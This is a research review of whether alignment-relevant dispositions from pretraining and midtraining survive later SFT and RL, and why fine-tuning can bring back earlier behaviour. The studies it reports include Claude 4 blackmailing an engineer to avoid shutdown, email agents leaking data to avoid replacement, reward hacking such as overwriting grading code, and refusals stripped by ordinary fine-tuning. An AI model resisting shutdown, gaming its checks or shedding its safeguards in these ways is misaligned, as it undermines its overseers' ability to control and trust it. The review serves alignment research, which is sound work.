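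Joshi and colleagues also compared SFT with an on-policy method that isn't RL. In self-distillation, the model writes an answer, and a slowly updated copy that is given the correct example supplies the target probabilities for each token. With forgetting limited to 3 points, both methods gained about 36 points on chemistry and 28.5 on tool use. On bar exam questions, self-distillation gained 18.5 points and SFT gained 7.3. Self-distillation also worked over a wider range of learning rates than SFT. Training on the model's own outputs seems to help most when the new task is hard to learn without forgetting, or when developers can't test many learning rates.

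Models trained with RL can also forget a great deal. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier tests used old datasets that the models may have seen in pretraining. They chose five datasets from 2025, including ones on navigation and financial charts, and trained Qwen3-VL-4B on them in sequence.

| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end | Fall in points |
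|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| GSPO, a related RL algorithm | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |

RL still caused less forgetting than SFT, but far more than it did in Lai and colleagues' experiment. On general tests of image understanding, the original model averaged 59.5%, the RL models 51% to 53% and the SFT model 45%. The KL penalty reduced forgetting in this model, but Luo and colleagues found that it didn't consistently improve final accuracy across three model sizes. They point out that the penalty applies only to prompts from the current task, so it doesn't directly limit changes on earlier tasks.

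Results elsewhere are mixed. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found negligible loss of instruction following in models that other developers had trained further with RL. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), RL lowered scores on a hard knowledge test by about 5 points in Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B but raised them by 2.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B. For robot controllers, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that RL avoided severe forgetting only with a large pretrained model and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones.

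Less is known about long RL runs, since Shenfeld and colleagues' language models made only one pass through the data with RL and Chen and colleagues' made two. A KL penalty may also weaken over repeated stages. If developers train to the optimum with $\beta=1$, make the result the new reference model, and do this ten times in a row with the same reward, the exponents add up. The output that began at 1% reaches 99.6%, as it would in a single stage with $\beta=0.1$.

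When Lai and colleagues trained without a penalty, training became unstable on the last three of the seven tasks, and they had to restart it several times. On a test of whether a model describes objects that aren't in an image, the final model's score fell from 86.6 to 74.2 when it reasoned before answering. When it answered directly, its score rose from 82.2 to 87.6, so it could evidently still recognise objects.

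## Whether dispositions from pretraining survive post-training

Pretraining data includes a great deal of text about AI, from news reports to science fiction in which machines turn against people. A model may then behave the way these texts portray AI, a possibility that researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. Developers mostly rely on post-training to align a model, that is, to make it act in line with human values and their own intentions. A tendency from pretraining therefore matters to users only if it survives post-training.

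*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) defines a base model's alignment prior as the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour it produces when a prompt casts it as a certain character, such as an AI assistant. Researchers estimate this prior from how often the model picks a misaligned action across many situations.

### A test from the start of pretraining

Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model read ordinary text, and another read text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two read ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the total, and the AI took an aligned action in one model's documents and a misaligned action in the other's.

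Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The misaligned action would be useful to an AI for many different goals, for example by letting it avoid shutdown. After testing the base models, Tice and colleagues gave all four the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two given answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the 2,671 questions whose situations matched the synthetic documents. For the last column, the researchers told the model in the prompt that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

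| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | After SFT and DPO | The same, with the helpful-and-harmless prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Ordinary plus misaligned documents | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Ordinary plus aligned documents | 9% | 13% | 9% |

The aligned documents still made a large difference after post-training. Their advantage over ordinary text fell from 36 points in the base models to 22–29 points, depending on the prompt. With the helpful-and-harmless prompt, the advantage was equally large on the other 1,503 questions, which had no matching documents (7% against 31%).

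The misaligned documents made the base model slightly worse than the ordinary one, but after post-training it was better, at 21% against 34%. The final model still depended on its starting weights, so the effect of pretraining hadn't washed out, but the disposition had reversed. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. That can't be the whole explanation, since models trained on such documents only near the end of base training finished worse than the ordinary model, at 42% to 43%.

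The result also depends on the disposition tested. On questions about narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, post-training removed most of the differences between the models.

To see whether the prior would fade, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the post-trained models on another 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment rates generally stayed at their post-training levels, although earlier work on elasticity had predicted a return to base-model levels. But after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all four models gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, and no kind of pretraining consistently protected them.

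Each kind of pretraining had only one run, and the post-training included no RL. Its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users, not deception or power-seeking by an AI, so they did little to directly train the behaviour being tested.

### Values that need matching fine-tuning

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added values to the pretraining text by inserting short first-person comments into about a tenth of the documents. In these comments, an assistant character judged the text by a written list of principles. Models with 3 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens of this data, then received the same SFT as an ordinary model. On moral dilemmas that neither stage had covered, they chose the risky option about 18 points less often than the ordinary model. With 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the difference was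 only about 2 points.

The advantage on the dilemmas depended on the SFT answers being in the same character's voice. Most of it was missing when the SFT data used the original answers from public datasets. Minder and colleagues also varied the share of safety examples in the SFT data from 0% to 60%, which made little difference.

The researchers also removed every SFT example that cited a particular principle. The model with the special pretraining still cited the missing principle, on average 21% as often as it did after SFT on the full dataset, while the model with ordinary pretraining never did. Those citations must have come from pretraining. This is some of the clearest evidence that pretrained values can carry over to an assistant without matching SFT examples.

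Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the values of all the models, but the specially pretrained ones kept their lead. Resistance to harmful requests was much less durable. The success rate of one set of these requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the special pretraining gave no clear protection. Minder and colleagues have not tested RL, and they scored the dilemmas by answer probabilities rather than free responses.

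### Reasoning training and more distant tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training a more capable model on Tice and colleagues' documents. The researchers started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the aligned documents and another on as many tokens of the misaligned ones, while a third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect.

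On Tice and colleagues' questions, the finished models still ranked in the expected order, with the model trained on aligned documents first, the one trained without either kind of document second, and the one trained on misaligned documents last. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the questions without matching documents. All three models also chose aligned actions much more often than the original models had, which left less room for a gap.

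The order did not hold on tests that were less like the documents. Training on aligned rather than misaligned documents made little difference in most of the chat tests, which covered things like deception and compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models. The two exceptions were a test of whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid replacement, where the aligned documents led to better results, and a set of difficult trade-offs involving human well-being, where the misaligned documents did. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

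On the chat tests, models trained on either set of documents did at least as well as models trained on neither. OpenAI's researchers suggest that reading about alignment made the subject more prominent for the model, however the AI in the documents behaved. If so, the benefit had little to do with inheriting a particular disposition.

According to the paper's introduction, effects close to the training data "tend to disappear" after reasoning training, but the results still include a clear gap there. A better reading is that the disposition survived in a narrow form. The lack of a gap on the distant tests doesn't show that RL removed one, since the documents may never have changed that behaviour.

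### Claude's constitution and harmlessness training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result from Anthropic. The work began with the company's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Post-training might have accidentally encouraged this, through its safety data or through other tasks. Or safety training might not have covered such situations, leaving the model to fall back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI.

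Kutasov and colleagues now think this last explanation, the pretraining-prior hypothesis, is largely right. Claude 4's safety training was almost entirely chat, while the tests gave the model tools and a task. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, the model also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had attached good behaviour mainly to the Claude character.

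They then tried to change the prior with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), training on generated texts that resemble pretraining documents. Some texts discussed Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Others were stories about AIs that behaved well, though none were about blackmail. Training on a large collection of both kinds reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

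To test whether such gains last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four snapshots of a smaller Claude model and trained all of them with RL aimed at harmless behaviour:

- The baseline had only SFT on general chat and agent data.
- One snapshot had SDF on the constitution, followed by the same general SFT.
- One had SDF followed by high-quality SFT on harmlessness.
- One had SDF followed by SFT on questions about the model's own values.

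Kutasov and colleagues report that the improvements from SDF and better SFT lasted through RL and combined well with it. This is direct evidence that a disposition from synthetic documents can outlast RL, though the conditions were favourable because the RL pushed in the same direction as the documents. Only the first two snapshots isolate the effect of SDF, because the others also had different SFT data. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating.

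### Reasons that shape later learning

Documents can also influence what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this with preferences about cheese in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They midtrained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. Both copies then received identical SFT on conversations that expressed the preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The conversations fitted both explanations, so the prior from midtraining determined which one each copy learned.

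Li and colleagues then wrote documents about why an AI should accept its own replacement. They tested the models as email agents that discovered a plan to replace them and could respond by leaking data or endangering someone. Midtraining followed by SFT on simple conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. SFT alone, on conversations with written reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

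The advantage of midtraining can vanish with enough fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on as many as 80,000 conversations with reasoning, its misalignment approached zero with or without midtraining. The model without midtraining seems to have caught up, but the test can't detect any remaining difference when both models score almost perfectly.

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team reported similar work on Gemini 3 Flash. They midtrained the model on documents that described Gemini as having certain good traits, then fine-tuned it on chats that displayed those traits. Fine-tuning improved results on all four alignment tests, which differed from the training data in length, use of tools or pressure from the user. Midtraining improved results on most of the tests, and the gains from the two stages were often additive.

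Early versions of the midtrained model could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. The team also went weeks without a positive result from midtraining and often damaged the model's other abilities. A negative result elsewhere could therefore be due to weak documents or a poorly chosen checkpoint.

### How much contrary training a prior withstands

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter with fixed rules for sharing out the work or by hiring the cheapest crew. They midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about one policy or the other. After general instruction training, each copy learned the task from 8,192 decisions on which the two policies agreed.

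When the policies later disagreed, the copy midtrained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the copy midtrained on profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with decisions that favoured the opposite policy, and the rates fell to 13% and 46%. But in conversation, the charter-trained copy still showed knowledge of the charter and expressed a preference for rules over profit about as often as before.

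Part of a prior can fade even if later examples never contradict it. In another experiment, models learned an invented version of Python during midtraining and were then fine-tuned on only four of its eight unusual rules. After 1,024 examples, use of the other four had fallen from 75% to 50% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 48% to 9% in a Gemma model with 12 billion weights.

RL also weakened the prior in the crew task. In a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over a control after SFT, but by only 8 points after RL without written reasoning. Both RL models mostly chose the cheapest crew, although the training rewarded decisions on which the policies agreed. Perhaps the cheapest crew was easier to identify, so relying on price earned rewards more consistently. When the model reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest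 crew anyway.

Baines and colleagues also repeated Li and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with contrary examples added.

| Contrary examples in fine-tuning | Misalignment with midtraining | Misalignment without midtraining |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

The midtrained model became five times as misaligned, so its good behaviour was far from robust. But the prior had barely weakened, because the model's lead over the other model only shrank from 38 points to 34. With 20% contrary examples, its misalignment reached 67%, matching the original instruction-tuned model but still lower than without midtraining. An experimenter who measured only the midtrained model would have concluded that fine-tuning had erased the prior.

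The cheese experiment was harder to reproduce. Baines and colleagues tried both explanations in six models and tested whether midtraining changed what the models learned from the cheese conversations. It had a clear effect in six of the 12 cases and a marginal effect in one other. Most of their results come from single training runs.

### Documents about reward hacking

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, an earlier Anthropic study from 2025, compared several kinds of post-training. Hu, Wright and colleagues trained base models on documents about reward hacking (earning a high reward in a way that violates the intent of the task). One set of 150 million tokens described Claude as always doing this, and another of 92 million described it as never doing so. Neither set included demonstrations. In a Claude Haiku base model, the first set raised the rate of reward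 hacking from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second lowered it to 2.9%.

Hu, Wright and colleagues then applied either SFT or RL, using versions similar to Anthropic's post-training. Both removed the worst effects. Attempts to overwrite the code that graded the model's answers fell to or near zero, and the increase in deception disappeared except after one version of RL, which left a rise from 0.1% to 1.5%. Some milder effects survived, including small differences in reward hacking and in how readily the model agreed with a user's politics. These effects were generally larger after RL than after SFT, which fits the finding that training on a model's own outputs disturbs less of what it learned before.

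Another experiment suggests that SFT can stop a prior from affecting behaviour without erasing it, so the prior can still influence later learning. After SFT for helpfulness alone, all the models showed little sign of reasoning about how to maximise reward. Hu, Wright and colleagues then trained them with RL that rewarded both honest solutions and hacks. Every model hacked more, but those trained on text saying that Claude always hacks reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

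### Comparing the studies

The table lists the main experiments, with token counts for the documents or comments that carried the disposition. A test is "near" if it resembles situations in those texts and "far" if it doesn't.

| Study | Stage | Tokens | Later training | Distance of the tests | Effect that remained |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | SFT and DPO | Near | 9% misaligned against 34% |
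| Minder and colleagues | Pretraining | 2.7 billion | Matching SFT | Fairly far | About 18 points fewer risky choices |
| OpenAI | Midtraining | 340 million | SFT and reasoning RL, no safety training | Near and far | Clear gap near, no consistent gap far |
| Kutasov and colleagues | SDF on a base model | 14 million in the smallest story test | SFT and harmlessness RL | Far | Lead lasted through RL |
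| Li and colleagues | Midtraining | 41 million | Matching SFT | Far | 5% misaligned against 48% |
| Google DeepMind | Midtraining | — | Matching SFT | Far | Gains on most tests |
| Hu, Wright and colleagues | SDF on a base model | 92 or 150 million | SFT or RL | Fairly near | Weak effects, stronger after RL |
| Baines and colleagues | Midtraining | 190 million | SFT on the task | Near | 90% followed the charter, or 13% with 2% contrary examples |

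How closely the tests resembled the documents probably explains part of the disagreement, because the gap in OpenAI's experiment shrank as the tests became less similar to the documents. It can't explain all of the disagreement, since Kutasov and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found large effects on scenarios their documents didn't describe.

The match between the documents and the later training seems a better explanation. In the experiments with lasting effects on distant tests, SFT or RL usually taught values similar to those in the documents, whereas OpenAI's later training covered mathematics, code and reasoning. The documents also differed, with Anthropic's explaining principles and those OpenAI used describing how an AI acted in particular situations. No experiment has separated these two factors, for example by applying OpenAI's reasoning training to a model trained on constitution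 documents.

Token count alone is a less convincing explanation. OpenAI used about a sixteenth as many tokens as Tice and colleagues used in their main experiment, but Tice and colleagues also saw large effects from 500 million tokens added late, and Li and colleagues saw them from 41 million. A model with longer pretraining might still need more tokens. The best stage of training to add the documents is also uncertain. Adding them late worked well for Tice and colleagues but did not improve choices on Minder and colleagues' dilemmas.

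The role of fiction is unclear. Tice and colleagues found that stories about good AIs helped their base models much less than documents about specific high-stakes choices. Stories were, however, an important part of Anthropic's training mixture. Anthropic's stories often described a character's reasons and state of mind, and its models were more capable, but no one has tested the effect of either difference separately.

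Neither Tice and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues used RL, so their results don't show whether values learned throughout pretraining survive it. OpenAI's researchers warn that documents about AI safety might teach models to recognise alignment tests. A model could then score better on a test without behaving better in ordinary use.

### The argument that post-training dominates

In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's alignment. It notes that Claude 4 mostly behaved like the helpful assistant it was trained to be rather than a science-fiction robot. Claude 4 even seemed to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which most internet text doesn't reflect. The group adds that unwanted habits such as flattery looked more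 like products of post-training rewards than of pretraining text. It expects post-training to matter more as its share of total compute grows, and Minder and colleagues note that some developers already use about as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

OpenAI's results offer some support, since reasoning RL improved scores on nearly all the chat tests, even without safety training, and by more than the documents did. Anthropic's work on Claude also shows that a little post-training can have a large effect. Training on only 3 million tokens, in which the assistant advised users on ethical dilemmas, reduced misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to about 1%.

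But Claude 4 is an awkward example for the argument, because Kutasov and colleagues trace its blackmail largely to its pretraining prior. Post-training could mostly determine behaviour in ordinary chats while the prior still determines it in situations that post-training didn't cover. Covering such situations isn't enough either. In the first attempt to fix the problem, SFT on thousands of scenarios much like the tests, with the AI behaving well in every one, only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Improving the explanations in the answers reduced it by more.

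AI Futures Project also cites the study of reward-hacking documents, where ordinary post-training removed most of the effect. It adds that documents concentrated at the end of training are far more prominent than the same text scattered across the web. Both points are fair, though some milder effects survived. Tice and colleagues' filtered model partly answers the second point, because it tests the influence of ordinary web text. Removing most discussion of AI lowered misalignment from 45% to 31% before post-training and from 34% to 28% after it, with the helpful-and-harmless prompt. If this result holds in repeated runs, ordinary web text has a modest effect on misalignment.

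The share of computation is weaker evidence, since the group acknowledges that it knows of no formal argument connecting computation to values. The behavior that training rewards may matter more. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) gives the example of a model that learned from pretraining to expect AI assistants to be secretly misaligned. If it behaves exactly like an aligned model throughout training, it earns the same rewards, so alignment training has nothing to correct.

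The crew experiment is a simple example of this problem. Thousands of decisions fitted both policies, so midtraining determined which one the model followed. Another 164 examples that contradicted that policy were enough to change it. Developers can make this kind of correction only if they can find situations where the two dispositions lead to different behaviour.

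## Why later training can bring back earlier behaviour

Further fine-tuning often removes a model's most recently learned behaviour first, and the model may then revert to how it behaved before. Most of the evidence concerns safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, which developers usually add late and with far less data than pretraining uses.

### Refusals lost to ordinary fine-tuning

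In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often two chat models answered harmful test requests before and after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions. Before this fine-tuning, they gave some copies of the models extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 refusal examples.

| Model | Extra refusal examples | Answered before | Answered after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
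| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 0% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 256 | 0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% |

Other abilities declined less. In copies trained on science questions, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4% for Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% for Qwen.

Much of the lost safety behaviour was suppressed rather than erased. Training on ten safety examples brought the share of answered requests back to 0%. Starting each reply with an apology, which changes no weights, lowered that share from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model trained on 10,000 refusal examples, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model trained on 256. The larger safety set seems to have left more safety behaviour in the weights than the table shows.

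Guo and colleagues trace the failure to the last layers, which turn an internal signal that a request is harmful into a refusal. After fine-tuning, these layers still raised the scores of refusal words, but they raised the scores of words that begin a compliant answer more. Copying the final layer's activation from the earlier model restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But that activation almost completely determines the next token, so the test was almost certain to give a high figure.

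These results don't by themselves establish that the models reverted to earlier behaviour, because the experiment didn't compare the fine-tuned models with their pretrained versions. The new examples showed an assistant doing what the user asked, so the models may have learned to comply more rather than fallen back on pretraining.

### The elasticity account

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models are pulled towards their pretraining, and calls this pull elasticity. The paper won a Best Paper award at ACL, a language technology conference, in July 2025.

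They treat training as compression. A program can use a model's predictions to store text, and a token to which the model gave probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. The total number of bits is the training loss in different units, so a model trained on several datasets is in effect one code for all of them. A finite model can't fit everything, and fitting the largest dataset saves the most bits.

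The theorem considers a large dataset (pretraining), a small one (alignment) and a third, much smaller one that disturbs the model. As the third grows, the fit to each of the other two changes by an amount inversely proportional to its size. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force $F$ acts on both, so

$$F = k_1\,\Delta l_1 = k_2\,\Delta l_2$$

where $k$ is a spring's stiffness and $\Delta l$ the distance it stretches. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model and the dataset corresponds to the stretch.

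Suppose the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger than the alignment set. A force that stretches the alignment spring by 10 centimetres then stretches the pretraining spring by only 0.1 millimetres. Likewise, a disturbance that changes the model's divergence from the alignment data by 0.5 changes its divergence from the pretraining data by only 0.0005.

However, the theorem gives this ratio only up to a constant. In the proof, the constant is about $\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is a parameter of the assumed probability distribution, and the proof assumes $\alpha$ is large. With $\alpha = 10$, the two changes would differ by a factor of 10 instead of 1,000. The direction of the prediction is therefore more certain than its size.

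### Resistance and rebound in experiments

Resistance, one of the two parts of elasticity, is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. To test for it, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on general instructions, truthful answers or safe answers, and saved three checkpoints from each run. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones, and later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. But the two directions used different target texts, and the earlier checkpoints' outputs may be easier to predict.

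Rebound means that the more strongly a model has been aligned, the faster it returns towards its pretrained behaviour. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on a smaller number of negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers. Models with more positive training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster. The decline then slowed. They interpret this as resistance becoming the stronger effect near the pretrained distribution.

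The first drop was steeper with larger model size across Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, and with more pretraining across TinyLlama checkpoints trained on between 0.1 and 3 trillion tokens. The pattern appeared in a model with 72 billion weights, with DPO in the second stage, and when the negative reviews came first.

The second stage taught the opposite behaviour directly, so these results may only show that larger or longer-trained models learn any new data faster. The same shape of curve also appears outside alignment. *FOREVER* (2026) found that a small Qwen model learning ordinary tasks one after another had a rate of forgetting about seven times higher early on than later.

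The rebound result also fits the spring law poorly. A larger alignment set should make a stiffer spring, so the model with 10,000 positive examples should have moved less than the one with 1,000, but it fell faster. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the model's greater distance from the pretrained distribution, which is a different mechanism from dataset size.

### Joint and sequential training

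The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them in sequence. The difference matters a great deal. Suppose pretraining text refuses a certain request 1% of the time and the alignment data always refuses it. In a joint mixture of 1,000 parts to one, refusals make up

$$\frac{1{,}000\times 0.01+1}{1{,}001}=1.1\%$$

In sequential training, as in linear regression, the latest data has far more influence than its share of the total. If influence matched that share, safety training would hardly work, but Guo and colleagues' models refused every harmful test request after 256 extra examples. Pretraining volume can still matter by shaping the features and weights from which fine-tuning starts, but the theorem doesn't describe this effect.

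It also assumes that the datasets are independent and that their probabilities all follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues call this the main theoretical limitation, and say they haven't tested elasticity across all of pretraining and alignment.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) instead bases its argument on sequential gradient descent. The first updates may avoid the directions in weight space that safety depends on, but the curvature of the new loss turns later updates towards them. The paper derives that the decline in alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the decline by 16. This predicts a slow start, whereas elasticity predicts a fast one. In Guo and colleagues' Llama model without extra safety training, the share of answered requests was 75.4% after 100 ordinary examples and 71.2% after 5,000. This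 looks like a fast start, but a fourth-power phase could have ended within the first 100 examples.

### Volume, recency and narrowness

In Guo and colleagues' experiment, using 10,000 refusals instead of 256 lowered the share of answered requests by 30% in Llama and 7% in Qwen. If the volume of alignment data decided how much of it survives, the larger set should have protected the models about 40 times better. This result gives the spring law little support, but it doesn't refute the law, because refusal rates aren't KL divergences and may have been close to their ceiling.

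Recency explains why the latest training is vulnerable to further training, but not why some of it lasts. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on news articles, which raised its score on questions about them from 32.1 to 39.4. After further training on the same 100 ordinary examples, it still scored 37.9. Llama gained only 1.6 points from the articles, then lost 6.4 after training on the 100 examples.

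Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, introduced safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion pretraining tokens. After later fine-tuning on mathematics, the two earlier starts gave the safest models under ordinary sampling. But an earlier start also meant more safety data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recency. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) nevertheless takes such work to imply that the stage at which data is introduced determines how durably it shapes a model.

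The best direct evidence favours narrowness. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* analyses one step of SFT as the sum of a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's current outputs. In the simplest case, where a change in a token's score carries over fully from training prompts to test prompts, the rebound force is

$$-a\sum_i p_i^2+(1-a)\sum_j q_j^2$$

Here $a$ is the probability that the answer is aligned, $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ among aligned answers, and $q_j$ is the probability of token $j$ among the others.

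If a model refuses 90% of the time and always opens its refusals with the same word, while its other answers open with any of ten words equally often, the force is $-0.9\times1+0.1\times0.1=-0.89$. If the refusals also varied evenly over ten opening words, the force would be −0.08, about 11 times weaker. The expression has no term for pretraining data. SFT lowers the probability of the model's current outputs unless the new data supports them, and the effect is strongest when those outputs are all alike. For a mostly misaligned model the sign reverses, so misalignment should be unstable too.

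Experiments support this explanation. Models trained to give bad advice quickly returned to normal after training on good advice. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, safety training ranged from one refusal sentence repeated for every request to refusals in ten styles. Among models with equal safety scores, those trained on less varied refusals lost safety faster during later training, even when that training contained only ordinary instructions. The length of the first training stage had little effect on how readily behaviour returned to its baseline.

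Even after Gemma-2-2B had returned to its baseline behaviour, it gave the old safe answers a higher probability than the base model did. The typical probability per token was 35% after a long first stage and 32% after a short one, compared with 25% in the base model. The model also relearned safety faster after a longer first stage. A pull towards pretraining can't by itself explain these results.

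The content of the new examples also matters. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (April 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models on different sets of 3,000 ordinary instructions, chosen either at random or by the size of the gradient each example produced. They measured the KL divergence from both the pretrained and the aligned model, which is necessary to test for reversion.

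| Model | Gradients of the examples | Harmful requests answered | KL, pretrained model | KL, aligned model |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Largest | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random choice | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Medium | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Largest | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random choice | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medium | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

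Before this fine-tuning, the models had answered 2.1% and 3.2% of the requests. For each model, pretraining and the number of new examples stayed the same, so data volume can't explain the differences. The examples with the largest gradients were mostly questions that had very short answers in the data but that the aligned model would have answered at length.

Training on them brought the models closer to their pretrained versions, which is evidence of reversion. It is less clear that the pretrained state attracted them, since large gradients would move a model away from its aligned state anyway. Bach and colleagues checked whether these gradients pointed from the aligned weights towards the pretrained ones. They found modest correlations, from 0.18 to 0.41, in the last layer and none in the middle layers.

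### Late behaviour that lasts

Later training does not always bring back earlier behaviour. Tice and colleagues' models, for example, mostly kept their post-training behaviour through further benign fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested a harder case, behaviour learned through RL. They replaced 5% of a standard RL data mixture with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, across 12 domains from health to law. The resulting model beat one trained with the same amount of computation on the standard mixture in 44 of 53 alignment and benefit tests.

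They then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice and did the same to a model from before RL. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall, model before RL | Fall, model after trait RL |
|---|---:|---:|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

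Both models learned to give worse health advice, but in the RL model the damage spread much less to other subjects. The most recent behaviour lasted, which is the reverse of what recency would predict. That behaviour's variety across domains fits the narrowness account, though Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't change how varied it was in this test.

Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the other model in the comparison had no RL at all, so long RL of any kind might have produced the same resistance. They did test the model with standard RL, using prompts that asked for harmful medical guidance. Its average score fell by 0.25, compared with 0.12 for the trait model, while a prompt that encouraged careful guidance helped both models equally. So the trait rewards themselves seem to add some stability, at least against prompts. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining,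 that a little SFT brings one out only shallowly, and that RL can entrench it.

Entrenchment would work for bad behaviour too. Researchers have deliberately planted misaligned behaviours in models and found that some survived later safety training.

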